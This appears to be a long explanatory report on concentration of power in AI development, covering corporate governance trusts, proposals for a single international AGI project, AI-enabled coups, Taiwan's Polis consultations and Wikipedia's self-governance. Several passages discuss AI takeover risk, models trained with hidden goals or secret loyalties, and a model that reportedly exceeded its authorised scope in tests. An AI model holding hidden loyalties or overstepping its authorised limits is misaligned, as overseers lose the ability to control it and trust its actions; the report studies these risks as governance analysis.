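Christiano's appointment is some evidence that the Foundation will accept criticism. He joined the safety committee while saying publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. He also said that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify. But he has only one of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board, and much of what he sees there will be confidential.

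### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem with a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust could appoint a majority of its directors, while the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust is more independent than OpenAI's Foundation in one respect, because its members aren't mostly the same people as the directors they appoint. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without its consent. If that rule still applies, outside investors can't weaken the trust unless some of the founders agree, but the trust isn't protected from the founders themselves. The trust also hasn't faced anything like OpenAI's crisis of 2023. Its members could appoint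 directors who dismiss the chief executive, but they would still need Anthropic's employees to stay and Amazon and Google to keep supplying computing power.

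## Proposals for a single AI project

A few competing companies develop the most capable AI models. Several proposals call for a single project, under a government or a group of governments, to replace or overtake these companies. Supporters of these proposals mostly want to prevent accidents or stay ahead of China. But a single project would also deliberately concentrate the most advanced AI, and decisions about it, in one organisation.

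### From the Manhattan Project to MAGIC

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was to create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as surpassing anything China had created.

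The commission said little about how the programme would work. It wanted long-term contracts for leading AI and cloud companies and national priority for their supplies, so its plan might have funded several competing companies instead of merging them.

The commission's evidence of a close race was also thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its statement that the US and China are "neck and neck", but that statement is about important new technologies in general, and the leader varies from one technology to another. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". Misjudging a rival can be harmful. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their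 own haste.

"CERN for AI" is a looser idea, named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954 to share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI equivalent in 2017. Some versions would mainly give academics more computing power, which would spread resources. Others would build AGI, and these can't easily copy CERN's rule of publishing its results, because a laboratory can't both publish a model's weights and protect them from theft.

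The most far-reaching proposal, made by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis in 2023, is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so, though narrower AI would stay legal. The proposal doesn't explain how to persuade governments to agree to the ban.

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the most detailed plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. He models the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run the first global satellite network.

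| Proposal | Who would control it | Could others still develop AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| The commission's programme | The US government and its contractors | Yes |
| CERN for AI | A group of countries | In most versions |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine founding countries, with a US majority | Members couldn't, and other countries that tried would lose AI-related trade |
| MAGIC | Its member states | No |

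In MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing which values it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five of the other eight founders for these decisions. The other voters could never overrule the United States, because together they would hold only 48% of the votes.

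Leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. But half of the data centres would be in the United States, and a government willing to seize them might disable the switches first.

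Intelsat's monopoly didn't last. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, it faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and became a private company in 2001. An AGI project whose members ban rival training runs might never face such competition. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government.

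### Would one project be safer?

Competition gives companies a reason to cut back on safety testing, and a single project would have no Western competitor. It would probably be easier to protect from spies, because there would be fewer security systems to break into and the government would help to secure them. It would also be easier to stop, whereas a company that pauses on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026, gives its rivals an advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that one project could apply a single set of stopping rules without the risk that the least careful developer would gain from them.

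Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that these benefits are large. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models and want to seem more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would allow more time to slow down at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is similarly uncertain, because a single project would be harder to steal from but spies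 would make more effort to do so.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because the project would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else, and would work more closely with the president. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it says this could easily be wrong.

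The case for a single project depends heavily on how likely AI systems are to escape human control altogether. Most experts in this debate disagree far more about that than about institutions. If a single project cut the chance of AI taking over by a fifth, the risk would fall by 2 percentage points for someone who put it at 10%, but by 10 points for someone who put it at 50%. Forethought's researchers put it below 10%, which helps explain why they give more weight to the risk of dictatorship. MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, partly because he expects democracies that fear one another to insist on checks.

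Some people support a single AI project because they think centralisation is inevitable and would rather design the project early. Forethought agrees that early planning would be better if centralisation were certain, but doesn't think it is. High development costs favour having few developers, but not necessarily just one. If a competitive AI system cost $100 billion to develop and the market was worth $250 billion, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit.

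### Why coups have needed many people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and the German government fled. Wolfgang Kapp, the politician they put in charge, lasted four days. Workers went on general strike, civil servants refused his orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him money.

Successful coups need cooperation, though not always from many people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) counts more than 200 between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have been enough when other forces didn't intervene. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

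Forethought thinks that AI which surpasses top human experts could weaken this protection in three ways:

- Loyal AI workers: a leader could replace soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, with systems that follow that leader.
- Hidden loyalties: a system could appear to serve the public while secretly serving one person.
- Exclusive access: a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves, giving them far better strategic advice and cyber capabilities than anyone trying to stop them.

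A single project would make hidden loyalties harder to find, because nobody outside it would have the expertise to check its systems. If the government and army bought all their AI from it, one compromised model could affect both. Exclusive access to its systems would also become more likely, since no competitor would push the project to share them.

These dangers depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to hand much of their work to it. Researchers have trained models with hidden goals as a demonstration, but Forethought describes that deception as basic and easy to detect. Would-be dictators would also need systems they could trust, and could hardly rely on one that exceeded its authorised scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests. Developers have good reasons to fix that problem, though, and fixing it would also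 help anyone plotting to seize power.

Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. If that worked, the systems might resist a coup more dependably than human soldiers, who have taken part in hundreds of them. But somebody has to decide what the systems treat as lawful when a president and a court disagree, and a president who commands the army has a strong claim to make that decision.

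### One project or five

Having more AI projects gives more people a chance to abuse one, but it also puts more people in a position to stop the abuse.

Suppose that the leaders of any project have a 5% chance of trying to use it to seize power. With one project and no rivals, the risk is 5%. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one group of leaders tries is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

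If rivals have a chance s of stopping the attempt, five projects are safer when

22.6% × (1 − s) < 5%

This holds when s is more than about 78%. (If more than one group might try and rivals had to stop each attempt separately, the figure would be about 80%.)

That threshold is demanding, but it assumes that the leaders of a single project are no more likely to abuse their power than the leaders of one company among five. The single project's leaders could be more tempted, because they would have more computing power and fewer people watching them. The threshold falls quickly as the risk that they abuse their power rises.

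| Chance that a single project's leaders abuse it | Share of attempts that rivals must stop for five to be safer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 12% |

Courts and the army might also stop some attempts. If they are equally likely to stop an attempt in both cases, the thresholds stay the same.

The assumption that the companies are independent is more fragile. If one president could force all five to cooperate, they would offer little more protection than a single project. Rivals also need to be nearly as capable as the leader. They have been so far, since different companies have often taken the lead, but the first company to automate its own research might pull too far ahead for the others to stop it.

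The same reasoning is less favourable to having five projects when the danger is an accident, because any of the five developers could lose control of a system. The other developers would probably find it harder to stop an escaped AI than to expose a chief executive.

Dividing a system among many organisations doesn't guarantee accountability. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems that governments use for purposes such as surveillance and policing, in countries from the United States to China. Centralised systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight. But fragmented systems could also support authoritarian practices, because responsibility was spread so widely that it was hard to hold anyone accountable. Six cases can't show how common either problem is, and the study covers systems in use rather than the companies that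 develop models. The cases do suggest that having several AI suppliers wouldn't protect people much if one police force bought from all of them.

### Losing leverage without a coup

People could lose their influence more slowly, without anybody breaking the law. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI wherever it works better, even if nobody wants the overall result. The changes would reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer needed workers would have more money for lobbying, and governments that no longer needed workers' taxes would have less reason to resist the lobbyists.

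Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025), which compares AI to oil. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, because it doesn't depend on their work. The US federal government does depend on its citizens' work, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes made up about 84% of its revenue in 2024. If most income went to a few AI companies instead, the government could tax those companies and neglect everyone else.

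The evidence on whether oil makes governments more authoritarian is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil and minerals generally didn't make governments more authoritarian. Michael Ross, another scholar of oil and politics, thinks they have done so since the 1970s. AI could be worse than oil, because even the richest oil state still needs people as police and soldiers.

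Retired people have political power even though most of them no longer work. Many democracies spend more on pensions than on schools, because pensioners vote. But their votes count partly because judges, officials and soldiers respect elections, and because most workers expect to retire one day. A whole population without work might not have such reliable allies.

A single project could slow this process by reducing the competition that drives it. It could also worsen the intelligence curse, because a government that owned the only advanced AI would collect the income directly, without needing to tax a company that might object.

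### Seven safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single AI project safer if the United States centralised AI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Her recommendations draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't say how many experts were interviewed, who they were or what they were asked, so readers can't tell how many of them support each proposal.

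She is mainly concerned with accidents and misuse, and sets aside most of the risk from concentrated power. The table's last column covers how well the same safeguards would restrain a leader who wanted power.

| Safeguard | What it involves | Use against a power-seeking leader |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous capabilities and can object anonymously | Good, as long as people still do the work |
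| Pauses | Any technical worker can halt a training run for a short time | Limited, since a leader could use models that already exist |
| A board of experts | It must approve larger training runs and new uses inside the project | Good, if the leader can't dismiss its members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the safety work and estimate the danger | Fairly good, if auditors can inspect everything |
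| Crisis planning | Officials prepare for events such as theft, threats of war or an internal coup | Direct, but late |
| Verification | A laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | Small |
| Limits on automated research | The board restricts how much authority AI researchers have | Good, because people stay involved |

The pause rules make it easier to stop work than to restart it. Junior staff as well as the president could order an immediate halt, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord. The board would decide whether to restart after a serious warning, and would need more than a simple majority for decisions that might be irreversible.

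The board is therefore the most important safeguard and the most vulnerable. Hastings-Woodhouse bases it partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints with the Senate's approval. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. A law that creates an independent board may not keep it independent if the president can remove members for how they vote.

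She proposes limits on automated research for a different reason: people couldn't keep up with it. If AI made research 30 times faster, reviewing it might take 30 times as many hours. But keeping human researchers involved also preserves the kind of leverage OpenAI's employees had in 2023, when they threatened to leave.

In its report on coups, Forethought also proposes oversight from outside the project, shared by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries. No one person would control enough military AI to stage a coup, and the army would buy its systems from more than one supplier. Another option is for a central project to do only the initial training and safety tests, then let several companies adapt and sell the models.

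Forethought doubts that any of these checks would be as reliable as competition. A company with competitors shares its best models because its customers might otherwise go elsewhere, whereas a monopoly would share them only as long as its rules required it, and its leaders might find a way to change those rules.

### Accords and pauses in 2026

None of the steps companies and governments announced in the autumn of 2026 created a single project. Most fall short even of the commission's plan, because they leave the companies separate and give the government little control.

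In September, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies coordinate how quickly they advance, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accept evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised to match this commitment and that Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

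On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

Outside evaluators would spread information, and that could spread control too if they were free to publish their findings. By contrast, if the companies agreed on how fast to develop AI, half a dozen chief executives would set the pace that competition now determines. The public might be safer from accidents, but a customer or government that disliked the agreement couldn't turn to a rival. American competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a firm agreement would probably need the government's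 approval. That would give elected officials some say, though it might also draw the companies closer to whoever was in office.

In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and urged the industry to change course. Common Dreams quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who complained that Wang offered no real alternative. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models while the United States negotiated a deal with China, and said this would mean "taking power out of industry leaders' hands".

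In the United States, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

The bill would concentrate the power to stop AI development, which is much less dangerous in the hands of a few people than a Manhattan Project's power to carry it out. An agency that can only forbid a model can't use it to replace soldiers or officials. But it could still abuse its power by quietly exempting a company that was friendly to the president while halting most others. That company would then have the same lead as a single national project, but without the board or the auditors.

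## Public deliberation in Taiwan and volunteer editing on Wikipedia

Siddarth and colleagues favour two alternatives, Taiwan's online consultations and Wikipedia, that are at the opposite extreme from a single AI project. These examples help show whether wanting many people to take part is enough to keep control dispersed.

### How vTaiwan and Join began

In March 2014, student protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days over a trade agreement with China. In a talk transcribed by George Washington University (2020), Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run the protesters' network and later became digital minister, called the occupation a "demo" in the software sense. Tang meant that the crowd had shown it could discuss a complicated agreement in detail while legislators refused to.

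Many of the programmers involved belonged to g0v ("gov zero"), a volunteer network that builds alternative versions of government websites. According to Participedia, a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, came to a g0v hackathon that December and asked for a way to consult the public on new laws, and the volunteers built vTaiwan.

Its first case was a law on small private companies. High Impact Community Building (2016) reports that the consultation took three months and drew about 200 suggestions, 2,000 live-stream viewers and 20 in-person participants. The government promised to adopt any point that reached consensus or explain why it couldn't. Parliament later passed the bill.

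The government launched its own platform, Join, in February 2015. Its best-known feature is petitions, which the responsible ministry has to answer if 5,000 people sign.

### How Polis finds agreement

vTaiwan began with an ordinary online forum, which kept three volunteers busy full time and usually drew only tens of people. It then adopted Polis, an open-source program. Participants in Polis read one another's short statements and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements but can't reply to any, which leaves little room for quarrels. In vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, the invitation to the Uber discussion, the organisers asked people to start with "I feel" and to keep each feeling separate. They explained that they weren't counting heads. They wanted to find groups with different views, and opinions that those groups shared.

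The program does this in four steps:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between people as possible. Each person becomes a point on a map, close to people who voted similarly.
3. It sorts the points into a few clusters, which become the opinion groups.
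4. It scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it.

Suppose there are 800 people in group A and 200 in group B.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Second | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 |

A majority vote would favour the first statement, but Polis favours the second because both groups can accept it. (The real program also adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary non-agreement to each group's votes. If two people have voted on a statement and both like it, it counts as 75% instead of 100%.)

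The method protects minorities, since group B's opinion counts as much as group A's even though group B is smaller. But it also gives every cluster something close to a veto, so an organised campaign whose members all voted the same way could form its own cluster and block whatever it disliked. The method also rewards bland statements, such as that taxis should be safe, which almost everybody will agree with but which don't help a ministry decide who may drive one.

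### The Uber case

UberX let people without a professional licence carry paying passengers in their own cars, and taxi drivers wanted the government to stop it. In the summer of 2015, g0v ran a four-week Polis survey about UberX. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants, though other accounts give more than 4,000.

The voters soon split into two camps of similar size. One wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration, and the other liked using Uber. Since a statement needed support from both camps to score well, people began writing statements that their opponents might accept. One of the most successful was that the government should make the taxi industry improve its quality of service to match Uber's. This was fairly easy to support because it required nothing of Uber. It had 95% support across all groups, according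 to *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*.

Opinion remained divided on safety. In its published response to the survey, Uber noted that 81% of people who had used the service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with only 34% of those who hadn't. The company attributed the gap partly to misunderstanding and promised to publicise its safety measures better.

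The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August. The public chose much of what the meeting discussed, but the people in the room were mostly specialists and interested parties. The transcript at archive.tw (2015) includes introductions by two transport academics, one of whom had done research on taxis for the transport ministry. According to Tang, participants agreed that Uber's drivers should pay tax, display their registration and carry insurance.

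Hung (2020) writes that the government then adopted most of the recommendations. It created a new category of taxi that can only pick up passengers who book through an app. These taxis don't have to be yellow. Tang says in a conversation on archive.tw that they can charge more when demand is high, but not less than the metered fare.

This was a real result, and faster than many governments managed. But it didn't settle the dispute with Uber, which suspended its service in 2017 after the government raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and returned a few months later using rental cars. In 2019 the ministry moved to end that arrangement too. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that Uber would have to set up a taxi company and that its 10,000 drivers would need to pass another test. An Uber executive called on the government to "get everybody at the table". In *Service Continues*, Uber complained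 that the ministry had left it, its drivers and its customers out of the new consultation. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2015 consultation didn't oblige the ministry to hold another one like it. Uber eventually accepted the taxi rules.

### What became of the recommendations

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the laws that vTaiwan produced. *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology* quotes Shuyang Lin, one of vTaiwan's organisers, who counts more than 26 topics, of which 20 led to "decisive government action". Noveck writes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that over 200,000 people helped to craft 26 pieces of national legislation, but she may have counted every topic as a law. Government action can also mean a guideline or an announcement, so the number of laws is probably well below 20. Much of the evidence also comes from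 people with a stake in the project. Hsiao, Lin, Tang and colleagues wrote the standard case study, *vTaiwan*.

vTaiwan's influence faded early. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped to create it, told the Daily Beast that the government hadn't used it for any major decision since 2018. He said legislators didn't take it seriously because they had no duty to adopt its recommendations. Horton (2018), in *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, quotes Noveck's view that most such projects have this problem, and that it also costs them credibility with citizens. The pandemic then stopped vTaiwan's face-to-face meetings. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, from a book that Tang co-wrote, adds that the process took a lot of volunteers' time and covered a rather narrow set of subjects. By 2025 volunteers were running vTaiwan without direct government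 support, according to *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025).

The government took over some of the work. Each ministry appointed participation officers, who bring officials and the public together to work on selected petitions. By January 2020 they had handled 60 cases, Tang said in an interview on archive.tw (2020), while vTaiwan's total had hardly changed. In the best-known case, a citizen complained on Join that the tax-filing software was "user-hostile". The officers invited critics and designers to workshops, and the new version cut filing time from hours to minutes, according to RadicalxChange's *The Missing Half of Open Government*.

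Most petitions do not reach the threshold. The National Development Council's *109 年公共政策網路參與平臺公民參與情形調查報告* (2020), a survey of Join's members, records that 210 of 9,228 proposals, or about 2%, had passed it by September 2020. Even when a petition passes, the ministry can refuse it in its reply.

### Did half of Taiwan take part?

Siddarth and colleagues write that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million citizens have participated in vTaiwan and Join. The figure may come from Tang, who described an e-petition system "that has half of the population participating" in the 2020 talk. But the available numbers measure quite different things.

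| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe a few hundred thousand | People in all vTaiwan discussions together | Tang |
| 149,717 | E-mail addresses that logged in to Join from March to August 2020 | National Development Council |
| 5 million | Join "users" | Tang |
| More than 10 million | Unique visitors to Join | Tang |
| More than 30 million | Visits to Join | Tang |

Even 10 million visitors would be about 42% of the population. Websites usually count a person who visits on both a phone and a laptop as two visitors, and someone who reads one petition and leaves has barely participated. The number of addresses that logged in over six months equals about 0.6% of the population. The total since 2015 must be considerably higher, but there is no good evidence that it is close to half the population.

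The people who do take part are not typical. In the council's survey, 76% of Join's members had a degree, compared with 46% of Taiwan's internet users, and 83% were between 20 and 49. Tang has said that people of around 15 and around 65 participate most, but only 7.5% of the members surveyed were under 20 and 2% were 60 or over. Both could be true if the few teenagers and older members are unusually active. The survey isn't very strong evidence, since only 4.3% of the people invited filled it in. Half of the respondents thought the platform influenced policy.

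### How Wikipedia governs itself

Wikipedia gives volunteers more direct control than vTaiwan does, because their edits take effect without a minister's approval. Anyone can edit most articles. On the English edition, editors need an account that is at least four days old and has ten edits to change lightly protected articles. For the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict, the account must be at least 30 days old and have 500 edits.

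Wikipedia editors who disagree about an article are supposed to discuss the dispute on its talk page. If that fails, they can invite the wider community to comment, and an uninvolved editor judges which side has the better case under Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. Nobody may undo other people's work on a page more than three times in 24 hours. Administrators, whom other editors choose, can delete or lock pages and block users. An elected Arbitration Committee deals with serious misconduct but doesn't rule on what articles should say.

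The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit in San Francisco, owns Wikipedia's servers and name. In 2019 it banned an English Wikipedia administrator for a year without consulting the community. About twenty administrators resigned in protest, and the Foundation let the Arbitration Committee, which is made up of volunteer editors, review the case. The committee lifted the ban. Volunteers had overruled the organization with legal authority over the site, as OpenAI's employees overruled its board in 2023.

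### Oligarchy in wikis

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that as a democratic organisation grows, a small group of leaders takes control and begins to pursue its own interests. Shaw and Hill tested this in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014), using wikis on subjects such as video games and television shows rather than Wikipedia itself. The wikis were hosted by Wikia, a company co-founded by Wikipedia's Jimmy Wales.

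Shaw and Hill took the largest 1% of Wikia's 76,473 wikis and removed those with faulty data, which left 683. Using every edit from 2004 to April 2010, they compared the wikis week by week to see what happens as the number of contributors rises, after allowing for each wiki's age and activity.

All three of the study's predictions held. Larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators, and their existing administrators did more of the editing on the pages where a wiki makes its rules. These administrators also undid more edits by experienced contributors, a group defined in a way meant to exclude vandals. On a wiki about Seattle, the administrators appointed no one new after late 2005, although contributors kept arriving.

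The last two effects are much smaller than they look in the article. Shaw and Hill write that 1% more contributors is associated with 3% more rule-page edits by administrators and 5% more reversals of experienced editors. But their models use logarithms on both sides, with coefficients of 0.025 and 0.045, so doubling the number of contributors would raise these figures by only about 2% and 3%. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that for a typical wiki both effects amount to fractions of an edit per week. The effect on appointments is larger, since doubling the number of contributors lowers the odds of a new administrator in a given week by about 14%.

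An administrator who undoes an experienced editor's work may also be right to do so. The study is therefore good evidence that early members keep the formal positions, but only weak evidence that they use them against everyone else. Wikipedia is much larger than these wikis and has elections and an arbitration system, which most of them lacked. But it also has trouble replacing its leaders, and the English edition has about half as many administrators as in 2011.

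Control at Wikia became concentrated among a few people, as it did with search engines and social networks, even though nobody there was trying to build autonomous machines. The consequences are milder on a wiki because unhappy editors are free to copy the text and start again elsewhere.

### What AI has done to Wikipedia

Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that Wikipedia accounts for nearly half of the value of all Google searches. Their source, a study by Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht, found that Wikipedia links appeared in the results for 67–84% of common and trending queries. This shows how much Google relied on Wikipedia, but the study didn't estimate how much of the value of searches came from it.

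AI developers also rely on Wikipedia, both as training data and as a source for chatbots to search. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of automated programs collecting data. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the requests that cost the Foundation most to serve. In October 2025 the Foundation estimated that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed search engines that answer questions directly and young people's preference for social video.

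Fewer readers eventually means fewer editors and donors, because both mostly start as readers. "Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT" (2025), by Liang Lyu and colleagues, found early signs of this. Among new and popular articles, editing and reading fell more on subjects where ChatGPT could give a similar answer.

Wikipedia's volunteers also have to check and remove AI-generated articles. Creston Brooks and colleagues estimated that AI had written a significant part of at least 5% of new English articles in August 2024. AI can generate a convincing article with invented references in seconds, but an editor may need an hour to check it. In 2025 the editors made it easier to delete such pages quickly, and in March 2026 they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for light copy-editing and translation.

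In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as paying customers for fast access to its content. The articles are free to reuse, so these companies pay for the service rather than the volunteers' work, and the volunteers still earn nothing.

### AI as mediator

Polis can find statements that people agree on, but it can't write better ones. Several teams have tried using a language model to do this. In "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these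 predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the most promising drafts. The members criticise the winner, and the system revises it.

In one experiment, a participant in each group also wrote a statement, and the others preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Group members' views tended to move closer together after the process, and the revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms. Because the human writers were ordinary participants, the test doesn't show that the system is better than a professional mediator.

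Larger trials have used AI for more modest tasks. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry convened about 450 randomly selected citizens online to discuss AI and false information, using software to manage speaking turns. In early 2025 almost 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the area's future. They cast over a million votes, and a tool built by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results.

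Whoever controls the mediating model has subtle power over the deliberation, because participants can reject a draft they dislike but can't choose one the model never showed them. If the model's wording slightly favoured one side, a group of five would hardly notice, but the same bias would recur in every group that used it. Google owns the Habermas Machine and the model behind the Bowling Green summaries, so a tool meant to spread decision-making could end up depending on one of the companies with the most computing power.

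Polis is much easier to check because its code and votes are public. The web page that preserves the Uber discussion lets visitors apply other voting rules and see which statements rank highest. Organisers who use a language model could get some of the same protection by publishing the original comments, summarising them with models from several companies and letting participants vote on the summaries. Somebody would still have to decide which differences between the summaries matter.

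### Have these projects changed any decision about AI?

In a speech on archive.tw, Tang describes a "Civic AI" that communities train for themselves and contrasts it with centralised companies that extract people's data. In practice, the civic projects mostly coexist with those companies. For example, vTaiwan was part of a team that won $100,000 from OpenAI in 2023 to explore public input on AI. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was 10,000 times as large. Nothing suggests that the consultations have drawn money or researchers away from autonomous AI.

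Public deliberation in Taiwan and volunteer editing on Wikipedia have influenced some decisions about how people use AI. Taiwan's 2024 assembly supported requiring online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, at a time when scammers were using AI to impersonate celebrities. Parliament passed a fraud law with such a requirement that July. The government already wanted to act, so the assembly may have done more to strengthen the law than to bring it about.

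The public has had a smaller effect on the models themselves. Divya Siddarth, the lead author of the 2021 paper, later co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project. In 2023 the project and Anthropic used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disabled people, to the rules for its commercial model, Claude. OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people around the world in 2025 and changed parts of its own rules. Both companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept, and neither asked participants whether to train a more powerful model or when to release it.

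Wikipedia's editors have had more say, though only over their own site. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began testing AI-written summaries at the top of articles. Editors objected fiercely, and the Foundation, which can't run the encyclopedia without them, paused the test almost immediately. Elon Musk's xAI didn't need volunteer editors' cooperation when it launched Grokipedia that October with about 885,000 articles, some of them copied almost word for word from Wikipedia. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes and checks the text, and readers can suggest corrections but can't make them.

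## Open-weight models and decentralised training

Anyone who objects to how a developer runs an open-weight model can run their own copy, just as unhappy wiki editors can copy a wiki and run it themselves. But having a copy of a finished model doesn't give anyone a say in how the next one is developed. Decentralised training and voting by token holders are attempts to share control over development too.

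| Alternative | Who develops it | Who owns it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 | One company | Anyone can hold the weights | Anyone with enough chips |
| Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model | Three public institutions | Anyone can hold the weights and rebuild the training data | Anyone with enough chips |
| INTELLECT-1, which 30 providers of computers trained together | One company led the project and many others supplied machines | Anyone can hold the weights | Anyone with a powerful enough computer |
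| A project that token holders govern | Whoever the voters fund | Token holders, in proportion to their tokens | Whoever the voters allow |

### How far behind open-weight models are

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the leading model, not just statistically close to it. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average since 2023 at three months, so open-weight models don't seem to be catching up.

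The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Companies with closed models also keep some of their best ones to themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

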